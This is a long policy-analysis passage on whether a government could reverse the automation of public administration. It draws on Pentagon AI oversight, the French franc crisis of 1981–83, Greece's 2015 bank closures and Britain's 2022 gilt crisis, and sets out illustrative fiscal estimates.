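Some of the oversight the Pentagon neglects would cost very little. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten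 posts. Filling the other seven would cost $1.4 million a year, at an assumed $200,000 each, and would hardly weaken the United States against China.

### When faster decisions are worse

In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde criticise the pursuit of speed. They distinguish efficiency, which saves time and labour, from efficacy, which achieves the purpose of the war. They also distinguish precision from accuracy. The precision of a Swiss watch is useless if someone has set it three hours slow. Similarly, a targeting system can hit exactly the building in its database when the database is wrong.

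In Vietnam, American forces scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to find enemy supply routes, but the North Vietnamese easily fooled the system. Precision weapons made up 8 percent of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet the 2003 precision strikes on senior Iraqi leaders killed none of their targets and more than 100 bystanders. In Afghanistan, years of targeting on an industrial scale didn't stop the Taliban from retaking the country.

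This is convincing evidence that efficient targeting doesn't win wars by itself, but it is weaker evidence that an army can safely be slower than its opponent. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in all four wars, so the cases don't show what happens between equals. The critique also applies more to some functions than to others. Recognising a missile flying at a ship takes little interpretation, whereas deciding whether a man with a phone is a fighter may depend on things no sensor records.

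AI could improve some human decisions as well as speed them up. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that software might check a target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This might also give the reviewer more time, if the software finishes its checks early enough.

Escalation is a more serious objection, because a mistake by one automated force can trigger a response from another. Suppose a border defence system has a one in 10,000 chance each day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and firing. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one mistake is about 60 percent. If officers catch nine out of ten mistakes before the system fires, the chance falls to about 9 percent. These rates are also invented, but waiting for a person to check clearly has some military value, especially between nuclear powers. A state may still automate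 if it fears that its rival will strike first. Whether the two could agree to hold back is a separate question.

Command also involves choosing what to fight for, persuading allies and keeping troops supplied, and faster target selection does little for any of these. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants argued that American strategy assumes a technological lead will automatically become a military advantage. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, an opinion piece, objects that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts AI instead of how reliably the AI works. The Emirates have given their ministers a similar incentive to adopt AI quickly.

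These objections justify keeping people in charge of many military decisions, including most decisions to attack, but they don't justify requiring a person to approve every interception or blocked connection. A country that required this could lose ships and networks to a rival that didn't.

### Whether the pressure spreads to civil offices

If defence needs automation, some may argue that the whole state does too. Pressure to automate could spread from defence to the rest of government through the economy, shared systems or the budget.

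A richer country can buy more weapons, so any civil policy that lowers output also weakens defence. The effect is small unless the loss keeps growing. If two countries with equal output each spend 2.5 percent of it on defence, and human administration costs one of them 1 percent of output once, that country can match its rival's defence budget by spending 2.53 percent. If human administration instead slows its annual growth by half a percentage point for 25 years, it has to spend about 2.8 percent. The burden becomes heavy only if growth is two points slower, which raises the required share to 4.1 percent after 25 years.

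Shared systems link defence and civilian government more directly. Hegseth's strategy covers the Pentagon's own offices as well as its weapons, and Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put commercial language models on both classified and unclassified networks. A civil ministry could easily buy the same product. In his memorandum, Trump also asks for the rules on AI in national security systems to match the civilian rules where appropriate, and over time the military rules could influence the civilian ones. Intelligence agencies may want tax and benefits records in a form that their software can search.

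A government can use the same software in its army and its civilian offices and still have officials decide pension claims. A tax office can use the army's model to find documents and have an inspector make the assessment. It will probably need automated cyber defence because foreign attackers want its data, but it can automate that without automating decisions about what taxpayers owe. The law can also treat defence and civilian uses differently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

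Some defence offices work much like civil ones. They award contracts, check that weapons are safe and approve connections to networks, and delays can leave troops without equipment for months. In September Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days, each obstacle gets a named owner and a deadline, and one service can't repeat another's safety review without good reason. The order includes AI software for allocating radio frequencies, but most of it changes how people work, so human offices can evidently become faster when a powerful official wants them to.

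Interstate competition would most plausibly limit reversal through budgets. The middle estimate of the fiscal penalty, with administrative pay at 3 percent of GDP, was 0.45 percent of GDP. That is 18 percent of a defence budget of 2.5 percent of GDP, and slightly more than the 0.4 percent of American GDP that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. NATO members agreed in 2025 to aim for core defence spending of 3.5 percent of GDP by 2035. A government that has to find another 1 percent of GDP for its army will look for savings everywhere, and the pay of human caseworkers is an obvious target. In a long war, it may also want the caseworkers' labour.

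A government that needs more money for defence could still raise taxes or cut something else. The military threat determines how much money it must find, but not which civilian service must provide it. Ministers who automate benefits casework to pay for missiles have decided that keeping human caseworkers matters less than their other spending, and voters can disagree with that decision.

Some countries have long combined automated defences with slow civil offices. Since 1993, Japan has had destroyers with the American Aegis combat system, which can engage incoming missiles automatically while the crew supervises. Japanese hospitals were still faxing Covid reports in 2020. Ukraine has modernised both its army and its civil services, but it launched Diia, an app for many public services, two years before the full-scale invasion. Older weapons such as Aegis didn't depend on the general-purpose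 AI that ministries can now buy, so automating defence without also automating civil offices may take more deliberate effort than it did in Japan.

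## Capital flight and the French reversal of 1981–1983

Money can leave a country long before a rival could build an army. Its owners need not wish the government harm; they only have to expect their savings to be worth more elsewhere. France is the usual example of a democracy whose elected programme came under this pressure. In May 1981 voters elected the socialist François Mitterrand president. By the end of March 1983 his government had devalued the franc three times and adopted austerity, cutting spending and raising taxes to reduce demand. If capital flight forced his government to abandon the programme voters had chosen, it might also prevent a government from bringing back human officials when voters wanted them.

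### Why governments depend on private investment

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in every market economy. Voters punish governments for unemployment, but governments can't order firms to invest or hire, so they have to offer inducements such as low taxes. Firms have this influence even if they never lobby, because they invest less when a new law lowers the profits they expect, and the government gets blamed for the lost jobs. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, a review of his work, separates this problem from his claim that the corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory.

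In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined the theory with a formal model and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners of capital is compatible with continued private investment.

For example, suppose a government taxes the profits that owners take out of their firms at 20 percent and leaves reinvested profits untaxed. An owner who withdraws €100 today keeps €80. If she instead reinvests the €100 at 8 percent and withdraws €108 a year later, she keeps €86.40. Waiting still earns her 8 percent after tax, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

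The difficulty comes before the tax takes effect. An owner who expects it to start next year can have €100 now or €86.40 later, so she takes the money out. A government may therefore be most exposed between winning an election and carrying out its programme. Owners who can move their money abroad have even more reason to act early. On 11 May 1981, the day after Mitterrand won the French election and before he took office, large sums left the country and the franc fell to its floor, according to CVCE (2013), a Luxembourg research centre on European integration.

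### How capital flight threatens a fixed exchange rate

The franc had a floor because France belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), which eight countries had joined to keep their exchange rates stable. The franc could move at most 2.25 percent above or below an agreed central rate against each of the other currencies. When people sold enough francs for German marks to push the franc to its floor, the Bank of France had to buy francs with its foreign currency reserves. It couldn't print marks and could borrow them only for a while. As the reserves ran down, the government could raise interest rates to make francs more attractive, negotiate a lower central rate, or leave the system.

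A fixed exchange rate that people no longer trust gives speculators a very good bet. Suppose they see an even chance that marks will cost 8 percent more francs within a month. Anyone who switches into marks gains 8 percent if the franc is devalued and loses little if it isn't. To make francs equally attractive, French interest rates would have to exceed German ones by about 4 percentage points for that month, or about 60 a year with compounding. Firms and home-buyers couldn't pay such rates for long.

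France partly avoided this choice through exchange controls, which restricted what residents could do with foreign currency. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry (1995) note in *The Political Economy of French Economic Policy and the Transition to EMU* that the controls separated interest rates inside France from those on francs traded abroad.

But exchange controls can't easily stop firms from changing the timing of their payments and receipts. If a country's imports and exports each equal a fifth of its annual output, and importers pay a month early while exporters bring their earnings home a month late, the central bank temporarily loses foreign currency worth about 3.3 percent of annual output. That is more than France's trade deficit in 1982.

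### An expansion out of step with the neighbours

The new government raised the minimum wage by 10 percent and family allowances by 25 percent. It also cut the working week to 39 hours, added a fifth week of paid holiday, lowered the retirement age to 60 and introduced a wealth tax. The reforms also included thousands of additional public-sector jobs, according to Phenomenal World (2021). In 1982 the government nationalised five industrial groups and most of the banks. By the end of that year, state-owned firms accounted for 24 percent of French industrial turnover, according to de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry.

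Historians now consider the budget stimulus fairly small. *France's 1983 “turn toward austerity” as a regulatory process* (Eloire 2020) puts it at 1.7 percent of GDP, and *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was* (Fulla 2023) puts it at 1 percent. Both give a higher figure for the conservative government's stimulus of 1975. The budget deficit peaked at 3.2 percent of GDP in 1983, which was modest compared with other large economies.

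The timing of the stimulus did more damage than its size. France's main trading partners were holding down demand to fight inflation after the 1979 oil shock, although many forecasters expected world growth to return in 1982. French output grew by 1 percent in 1981 and 2.5 percent in 1982, while West Germany's grew by 0.5 percent and then shrank by 0.4 percent. French households therefore had more money to spend on imports, but German customers had no more to spend on French goods. France's trade deficit rose from 0.8 percent of GDP in 1981 to 2.1 percent in 1982, and unemployment rose from 6 to 6.6 percent despite the stimulus.

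Inflation was a separate problem. *Austerity for France*, a newspaper report from June 1982, put it at around 14 percent in France and 5 percent in West Germany. At a fixed exchange rate, that gap raises French prices by about 8.6 percent relative to German ones within a year, nearly twice the full width of the franc's exchange-rate band. France would have had to lower its inflation or devalue repeatedly, whichever party was in power.

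### Three devaluations and a change of policy

Each time France devalued the franc, Germany raised the value of the mark, so the exchange rate between them moved by more than the French devaluation alone.

| Date | Change in the franc | Change in the mark | Rise in the price of a mark in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | −3% | +5.5% | 8.8% |
| June 1982 | −5.75% | +4.25% | 10.6% |
| March 1983 | −2.5% | +5.5% | 8.2% |

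Over 18 months, the mark rose 30 percent against the franc. This more than offset the difference in inflation over the same period, and French firms remained fairly competitive afterwards.

The government also began to abandon its expansion long before March 1983. In October 1981 the finance minister, Jacques Delors, froze 15 billion francs of spending, and a month later he publicly called for a pause in the reforms. A first austerity plan accompanied the second devaluation in June 1982. Wages had risen in line with past inflation, so one price rise led to the next. Delors instead tied public-sector pay to a much lower inflation target, and most private employers did the same.

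Mitterrand's advisers wrote confidential memos about France's foreign currency reserves. They feared that a widening trade deficit would lead speculators to sell francs, that the Bank of France would exhaust the reserves defending the exchange rate, and that France would have to leave the European Monetary System. Eloire doubts that the danger was as great as they thought. Much of the deficit was a temporary result of the devaluations themselves, which raised import prices before firms and households could cut back, and by 1983 trade had nearly returned to balance. But the austerity plans also reduced imports that year, so the recovery doesn't show that France could have kept its original policy.

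In March 1983 the left lost ground in municipal elections. Mitterrand took more than a week to decide how to respond, and on 21 March he chose to stay in the EMS. Four days later Delors announced measures to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs, or about 1.6 percent of output, roughly as much as the stimulus had added. The measures included a forced loan and a 1 percent surcharge on taxable income. *The Battle for the Franc* (Painton, Bonfante and Sancton, 1983) reported that French travellers could take only $285 abroad.

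### Whether Mitterrand had a workable alternative

The case that markets forced the decision depends on how close France was to needing a rescue. The historian Laurent Warlouzet argues in *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis* that March 1983 was a genuine turning point, caused by fear of a financial crisis and of intervention by the International Monetary Fund. Britain had turned to the Fund in 1976 and Italy in 1977. Negotiations with West Germany largely resolved the crisis, but France had to promise stricter policies to get German monetary support, according to CVCE's *The consolidation of the ‘Franco-German duo’ (1982–1989)*.

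Others emphasise that Mitterrand chose Europe. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry argue that French leaders valued a stable exchange rate for its own sake, and that only a France with low inflation and a stable currency could hope to share leadership of Europe with Germany. Mitterrand also had security reasons to stay close to Bonn, because the stationing of American missiles in West Germany was dividing the country.

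A group of ministers, advisers and businessmen, later known as the "evening visitors", urged Mitterrand to leave the EMS and let the franc float so that France could cut charges on firms and stimulate investment. Eloire traced the views of 34 people involved in the decision. The number favouring austerity rose from 6 in 1981 to 21 in 1983, while the number favouring stimulus fell from 14 to 9. Even in 1983, 8 wanted to leave the EMS and 16 opposed it. The evening visitors disagreed about the purpose of leaving, and two of their most important ministers, Laurent Fabius and Pierre Bérégovoy, backed down near the end. Their opponents in the ministries met constantly and refined their arguments together.

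This account explains how one side won, but it doesn't show that the other policy would have worked. If the franc had fallen by 20 percent after leaving the European Monetary System, foreign currency would have cost 25 percent more. With imports at a fifth of output, the import bill would at first have risen by about 5 percent of output. France would have had to export more, consume less or borrow the difference from already nervous lenders. A floating franc might have preserved the country's reserves, and perhaps some jobs later, but it would hardly have prevented a fall in households' purchasing power.

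Devaluing earlier would probably have been better. Some of the first studies of the period concluded that the government's mistake was to begin the stimulus without an immediate and significant devaluation of the franc. Two of Mitterrand's ministers, Michel Rocard and Jean-Pierre Chevènement, had urged such a devaluation in May 1981. It would have raised import prices but left speculators less to gain from waiting for the next devaluation.

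Mitterrand seems to have had a real choice about the exchange-rate system and the speed of adjustment, but little chance of continuing the 1981 expansion unchanged. *Analyzing economic policy through social factors*, a later study of the same archives, also finds that external pressure alone doesn't explain the decision, and neither does ideology or the advisers' work.

The franc's next crisis, in the summer of 1993, shows that investors don't attack only left-wing programmes. Speculators sold the franc although France had a conservative government and low inflation. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry attribute the attack to doubts that France could sustain its policy with unemployment so high. European governments relieved the pressure by widening the exchange-rate bands to 15 percent on either side. In both crises, investors bet against a promised exchange rate that they thought the government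 would find too painful to defend.

The French crisis of 1981–83 was also partly competitive in the sense relevant to a reversal, because its severity depended on what other countries did. If West Germany had stimulated its economy at the same time, it would have bought more French goods and France's trade deficit would have been smaller. France's higher inflation would still have been a domestic problem.

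### What survived the turn

Many of the 1981 reforms outlived the change of policy, some of them by decades.

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Budget stimulus | The government began to withdraw it in late 1981 and had abandoned it by March 1983 |
| Indexation of wages to past inflation | Delors ended it, and later governments kept inflation low |
| Nationalisations | They lasted until a conservative government began selling the firms in 1986 |
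| Wealth tax | Conservatives abolished it, socialists restored it in 1989, and since 2018 it has covered only real estate |
| 39-hour week | It lasted until a later socialist government introduced the 35-hour week from 2000 |
| Retirement at 60 | It lasted until a law of 2010 began to raise the age |
| Fifth week of paid holiday | It is still in force |

Retirement at 60 took effect on 1 April 1983, a week after Delors announced his austerity measures. That July parliament passed a law strengthening the status of civil servants, which Anicet Le Pors, one of the four communist ministers, had prepared. The government also increased social benefits to soften the effects of factory closures. Fulla cites these benefits as one reason not to treat 1983 as a conversion to Margaret Thatcher's policies.

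The government first dropped the measures that directly raised demand or prices, while legal rights lasted much longer. A right to a human decision would be more like the shorter working week than the stimulus, because it would impose a recurring cost that an economy can adapt to, and its beneficiaries would notice if the government took it away. The nationalised firms returned to private owners just after voters elected a parliament that wanted to sell them, so capital flight was not the immediate cause.

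French unemployment, however, stayed above 9 percent from 1983 to 1990, while the share of income going to profits rose. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry conclude that wage-earners bore most of the cost of bringing inflation down. A government might likewise keep human officials through a currency crisis and shift the economic losses onto other people.

### Whether restoring officials would set off the same chain

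The French crisis began with rising imports, and reversing automation would add few imports. Suppose the reversal costs 0.45 percent of GDP, the middle estimate with the larger payroll. If the government borrows the money and newly hired officials spend a quarter of it on imports, the trade balance worsens by about 0.11 percent of GDP, compared with 1.3 percent in one year in France. If taxes pay for the officials, taxpayers buy fewer imports and the effect is close to zero. A country that rents its AI systems from American companies might improve its trade balance by hiring residents instead.

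The link through inflation is also weak. If household consumption is 55 percent of GDP, paying for the same reversal through a sales tax would raise consumer prices once, by about 0.8 percent. That is less than a tenth of the gap that opened each year between French and German prices. Hiring could push up wages if the government needed many clerks quickly during a labour shortage. But a single rise in prices drops out of the inflation rate after a year unless wages and other prices keep rising in response, as indexation caused them to do in France.

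Owners of capital have less to fear from human caseworkers than from nationalisation, because returning pension claims to officials doesn't take anyone's property. Companies that supply the AI would lose contracts, though, and investors waiting for permits might expect delays. Other investors might see the reversal as a first step towards banning AI in private firms. On Przeworski and Wallerstein's reasoning, that expectation could reduce investment even if the ban never came. A government could limit the damage by announcing early which functions it would return to officials and which private uses of AI it would leave alone.

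The exchange-rate link has changed most since 1983. France now uses the euro, so speculators can no longer attack the franc, and countries such as Britain and Japan let their currencies float, so they have no promised rate to defend. A floating currency can still fall sharply, but the fall makes exports cheaper and doesn't oblige the central bank to spend its reserves. Denmark, which ties its krone closely to the euro, is more exposed to the kind of attack the franc faced. But France lifted its capital controls between 1986 and 1990, and EU law now forbids most restrictions on moving money abroad. Savers can therefore move their money out more easily than they could in 1983, which may raise the government's borrowing costs.

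The shock could be larger if the party that restores human officials also promises higher benefits and public ownership of AI companies, because investors would respond to the whole programme. Mitterrand's public hiring was part of a similar package. If a crisis followed, a finance minister might call the restored caseworkers an unaffordable luxury, even though they had done very little to cause it.

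Voters might have trouble checking that claim. The French dispute over austerity was mostly private, and the newspaper *Libération* revealed it only on 14 March 1983, a week before the decision. Mitterrand's advisers had some reason for secrecy, since news that the reserves were falling could have made people sell francs faster. A government deciding whether to keep its benefits officers would have much less reason to hide the figures.

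## Bond markets, Greece in 2015 and the United Kingdom in 2022

Unlike France in 1983, most rich countries today have no exchange rate to defend, but nearly all of them borrow. A government that restored human officials would therefore still need people to buy its bonds. Lenders have twice helped to defeat an elected government's programme in recent years. Greece's left-wing government gave up much of its programme in July 2015, after less than six months in office. Britain's Conservative government gave up most of its tax cuts in October 2022, less than four weeks after announcing them.

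### How lenders put pressure on a government

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at today's price, so the yield rises when the price falls. If a bond pays £4 a year for 30 years and then repays £100, someone who buys it for £100 earns 4 percent. If investors start to want 5 percent, they will pay only about £85 for it, and the government will have to offer about 5 percent on any new 30-year bond.

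The government goes on paying £4 a year on the bonds it has already sold. Higher yields cost it money only when it borrows more or when old bonds fall due, because governments mostly repay old bonds by selling new ones. This is refinancing. If a government refinances an equal share of its debt each year, the extra interest after t years is

extra interest = D × Δy × t / M

where D is the debt as a share of GDP, Δy is the rise in yields and M is the number of years it takes to replace all the debt. With debt of 100 percent of GDP, a rise of one percentage point and ten years to replace the debt, the government pays an extra 0.1 percent of GDP in the first year and 1 percent in the tenth. This normally leaves time to respond. Higher yields become an emergency if investors stop buying at any rate the government can afford, or if falling bond prices threaten the banks and funds that own the bonds.

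Central banks can relieve both kinds of emergency. As lenders of last resort, they lend to banks whose depositors want their money back, and take bonds and other assets as security. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes how central banks have extended this support to markets in which pension funds and other non-banks trade. A central bank can also create money and buy the government's bonds with it. A state that borrows in its own currency can therefore always create the money to pay its lenders, although creating too much causes inflation. Greece used the euro, so it could not order its central bank to create money and buy its bonds.

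### Greece in 2015

On 25 January 2015 Greek voters made Syriza the largest party in parliament. Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, had promised to end austerity and stay in the euro. Greece had largely lost access to bond markets in 2010. It managed two small bond sales in 2014, but by then the other euro countries, the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank (ECB) held roughly three quarters of its debt. They had lent on condition that Greece cut spending and raised taxes, and Tsipras needed the last €7.2 billion of their loans to meet repayments due that summer.

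Greek savers feared that Greece would leave the euro and their deposits would be converted into drachmas worth far less. Households and firms had about €160 billion in Greek banks at the end of 2014 and about €122 billion at the end of June 2015. The banks couldn't call in mortgages to pay out this money, so they borrowed it from the Bank of Greece as emergency liquidity assistance. The ECB set a ceiling on these loans and raised it repeatedly, to nearly €90 billion. This kept the banks open, but it also meant they would run out of cash soon after the ECB stopped raising the ceiling.

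In the last week of June, talks with the creditors collapsed. Tsipras called a referendum on their terms, and the other euro countries refused to extend the loan programme beyond 30 June. On 28 June the ECB kept emergency lending to Greek banks at its 26 June level (ECB, *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015) and said it would not raise the amount (DW, *ECB maintains funding for Greek banks*, 2015). The Greek broadcaster Skai (2015) pointed out that an unchanged ceiling would squeeze the banks because withdrawals were increasing.

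The government closed the banks the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 30 June it missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF. On 5 July, 61 percent of voters rejected the creditors' terms. A day later the ECB again left the ceiling unchanged and adjusted the haircuts on the banks' collateral, according to its *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015). A haircut is the discount a lender applies to an asset that a borrower pledges. With a haircut of 40 percent, a bank can borrow €60 against an asset worth €100, and with a haircut of 50 percent, only €50. The ECB explained that the Greek state's finances affected the banks through the collateral they used.

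On 13 July, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted tax rises, pension cuts and privatisations much like those voters had just rejected. In return, the creditors offered up to €86 billion over three years. The banks reopened a week later, though some limits on moving money lasted until 2019. Tsipras won another election in September 2015, but by then he was promising to carry out the creditors' programme.

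Bond investors had little part in this, because Greece was selling them almost no bonds. Savers started the run on the banks, but the banks could have kept paying them if the ECB had kept raising the ceiling. The ECB's defenders argue that it is not allowed to support insolvent banks, and that these banks depended on a state close to default. Its critics reply that the state was close to default partly because official creditors were withholding loans. Either way, official institutions applied most of the pressure. If Greece had had its own currency, its central bank could have supplied the cash, though the currency would probably have fallen steeply.

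The creditors also made demands about how Greece staffed and organised its offices. Earlier in 2015 the government had rehired several thousand public employees, including cleaners whom the finance ministry had dismissed. Under the July agreement, Greece had to reconsider laws that broke its earlier commitments, or find equivalent savings where people had already gained rights under those laws. Greece could therefore in principle keep the staff if it found the money elsewhere. The creditors also insisted on an independent tax authority, which began work in 2017. A government that depends on official lenders might likewise face demands to automate particular offices if the lenders believed this would save money.

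### Britain's tax cuts of September 2022

Britain had its own currency and central bank, and investors were still buying its government bonds, or gilts. On 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced almost £45 billion a year of tax cuts without spending cuts to pay for them. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) called this the biggest package of tax cuts in 50 years. It forecast that borrowing would still be over £110 billion, or 3.9 percent of GDP, in 2026–27. The official forecast in March had been £32 billion, and the tax cuts accounted for over half of the difference.

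Investors had other reasons to worry that week. Kwarteng had not published a new forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official budget watchdog, and the costings in HM Treasury's *The Growth Plan 2022* (2022) were provisional. The government had also promised to hold down energy bills, which Capital Economics thought could cost up to £150 billion over two years. The day before Kwarteng spoke, the Bank of England had confirmed it would start selling some of the gilts it owned. Private investors would therefore have to buy many more gilts while inflation was close to 10 percent.

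By 28 September the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. According to Alexander and colleagues, that was three times as large as any earlier move over a similar period. IFR's *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market* reported that the yield reached 5.1 percent that day, then fell below 4 percent after the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts.

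### How much of the rise came from forced selling

The Bank stepped in because pension funds were selling gilts they would have preferred to keep. British company pension schemes owe pensions decades into the future, and a fall in interest rates makes those pensions more expensive to fund. Many schemes protect themselves against this through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy long-dated gilts.

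*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme with £100 that puts £30 into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20 percent, the gilts are worth only as much as the debt, and the £30 is gone. The scheme still has £70 it could put in, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer first. If the money doesn't arrive in time, the fund has to sell gilts, which lowers prices further and forces other funds to sell.

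*Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), by the same economists, estimates how much selling by LDI funds lowered gilt prices. It compares gilts of very similar maturity within the same hour, some of which LDI funds had held heavily before the crisis and some of which they hadn't. Kwarteng's announcement should have affected both groups about equally, so an extra fall in the price of the gilts that LDI funds held was probably due to their selling. The extra fall peaked at about 7 percent.

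From this they calculate that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices, and that fiscal policy probably caused the rest. The calculation is rough and leaves out any effect of the selling on gilts in general, which would make the true share larger. The extra fall had disappeared by the end of October, as one would expect if the funds had sold because they needed cash. Hedge funds could have bought the cheap gilts sooner, but some seem to have waited for prices to fall further.

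The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts between 28 September and 14 October, although it had initially said it could buy up to £65 billion. It had considered lending through banks instead, but the LDI funds were selling gilts to reduce their debts, so new loans would not have solved their problem. The Bank announced the end date of the purchases at the start, so the funds had 13 working days to raise money, and the government could not treat the purchases as a lasting source of finance. By 12 January 2023 the Bank had sold all the gilts it bought.

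The government still withdrew most of the tax cuts. Kwarteng abandoned the cut in the top rate of income tax on 3 October and lost his job on 14 October. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the remaining package, and Liz Truss, the prime minister, announced her resignation the same week. The IFS warned that Hunt's reversals would not by themselves fill the gap in the public finances.

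The retreat was partly due to bond yields, but many Conservative MPs had also objected to cutting taxes for the highest earners. The government had to reduce its borrowing but could still choose which tax cuts to keep. Hunt kept the cut in National Insurance (a payroll tax), which made up about a third of the original package.

### What bond investors watch

Neither crisis suggests that investors care whether a person or a machine decides a pension claim. The political scientist Layna Mosley has studied which policies they do care about. In *Reflections* (2019), she recalls that her research grew out of a graduate seminar where some readings suggested that financial markets disliked left-leaning governments.

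*Room to Move* (Mosley 2000) draws on interviews with people who worked in financial markets and an analysis of what determined interest rates in developed democracies. It concludes that these governments face "strong but narrowly defined" pressure. Investors reacted to a few overall figures, above all inflation and the budget deficit, and paid much less attention to how a government divided its spending or organised its work. This makes sense, because a fund that owns the bonds of 20 rich countries and expects all of them to repay gains little from studying their benefits offices.

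Suppose two countries have the same inflation and the same deficit, but one spends more on caseworkers and less on roads. On Mosley's evidence, investors would demand nearly the same yield from both. They might demand a higher yield from the country with more caseworkers if they thought human administration would slow its growth year after year, because slower growth would reduce its future tax revenue.

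Mosley's evidence dates from before the euro crisis and covers countries that investors expected to repay. In later work on developing countries, she found that investors who fear default examine a much wider range of policies. Greece showed that a rich democracy can lose investors' trust too. A heavily indebted government therefore can't rely on investors to ignore how it runs its offices.

Rating agencies consider the quality of a government's institutions when they grade how likely it is to repay its debts. A reversal that badly slowed tax collection or the courts could conceivably lower a country's rating a little. But S&P and Fitch changed the outlook for Britain's rating to negative in the autumn of 2022 because they were worried about its borrowing.

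### A reversal compared with the tax cuts

Kwarteng's tax cuts would have cost around 1.5 percent of GDP by 2026, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Our Response to the Chancellor's Growth Plan* (2022). Capital Economics put the cost at 1.8 percent, and the IFS forecast implies 1.6 percent. The Resolution Foundation expected the deficit to rise by 2.3 percentage points of GDP, but that figure covers more than the tax cuts.

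The middle and high estimates of the fiscal penalty for human administration, each for a small and a large payroll, ranged from 0.15 to 2.16 percent of GDP. To guess how lenders would react if a government borrowed these amounts every year, assume that half of the 1.3-point rise in yields came from forced selling and the other 0.65 points from tax cuts worth 1.6 percent of GDP. A proportional reaction would then look like this:

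| Yearly cost of the reversal, all borrowed | Compared with the 2022 tax cuts | Rise in long-term yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of GDP | 9% | 0.06 points |
| 0.45% of GDP | 28% | 0.18 points |
| 0.72% of GDP | 45% | 0.29 points |
| 2.16% of GDP | 135% | 0.88 points |

These yield figures are probably too high for a calm year, because they include the effect of worries about energy support and the missing forecast as well as the effect of the tax cuts. They could be too low if investors were already nervous, or if another group of funds had borrowed heavily to buy gilts.

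The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) estimates that a one-point rise in interest rates would add £16 billion a year to British government borrowing in the medium term. A rise of 0.18 points would therefore add about £3 billion. The officials themselves would cost about £16 billion, which is 0.45 percent of the GDP forecast for 2029–30. Lenders' reaction would thus make the reversal about a fifth more expensive, which would be unwelcome but far less serious than the crisis of 2022.

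Borrowing £16 billion for the reversal could cause political trouble even if yields barely moved. Britain's main budget rule requires a surplus in 2029–30 on the current budget, which excludes investment. The OBR expects the government to meet the rule with £15 billion to spare, so on that forecast the extra borrowing would break it. But the OBR also reports that the median difference between borrowing forecasts made three years ahead and the eventual result is £34 billion. A forecasting error alone could therefore make the government miss its target by more than the cost of the reversal.

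### Which governments lenders could punish

The safest reversal is one that the government pays for from the start. If it raises taxes or cuts other spending to cover the cost, the deficit stays the same and investors have little reason to react. Publishing an independent forecast alongside the plan would also help, because investors would not have to guess the cost.

A rise in bond yields costs a government more when it has more debt. A lasting rise of one percentage point eventually costs 0.5 percent of GDP a year if debt is 50 percent of GDP, and 1.5 percent if debt is 150 percent. Britain's debt is about 96 percent of GDP, and the interest on it rose from £39 billion in 2019–20 to £109 billion in 2025–26. But heavy debt doesn't always lead to high interest rates. Japan has owed more than twice its annual output for years and paid very low rates for most of that time, helped by borrowing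 in its own currency and largely from its own residents.

A country without its own currency has less control over whether a central bank will buy its bonds. Since July 2022 the ECB has had a scheme for buying a euro country's bonds if their yields rise without good reason. To qualify, a country must meet several conditions, including compliance with the EU's budget rules. An unfunded reversal that broke those rules could make the country ineligible just as its yields were rising.

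*Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?* argues, by contrast, that a credible fixed exchange rate can reassure investors, because high inflation then hurts exporters and gives people who set wages and prices a reason to limit increases. Sharing a currency might therefore lower a country's yields in ordinary years but still leave it more exposed in a crisis.

Lenders would worry about an unfunded reversal even if every country made one, so most of this pressure would not come from competition between states. Rivals matter mainly because investors compare countries. If automated states cut their deficits, a country that kept its caseworkers could look like a worse borrower even though its own finances hadn't changed. That effect may be hard to distinguish from others. Ten-year yields rose in every G7 country between March and October 2026, and the OBR thinks Britain's increase largely reflects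 shared causes.

### AI savings that budgets already count

A government can create a gap in its budget without hiring anyone by cancelling savings it has already promised. In January 2025 the British government claimed that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity benefits of more than £45 billion a year, the same figure as Kwarteng's tax cuts. But this was an estimate of what might be possible, and ministers did not cut budgets by that amount.

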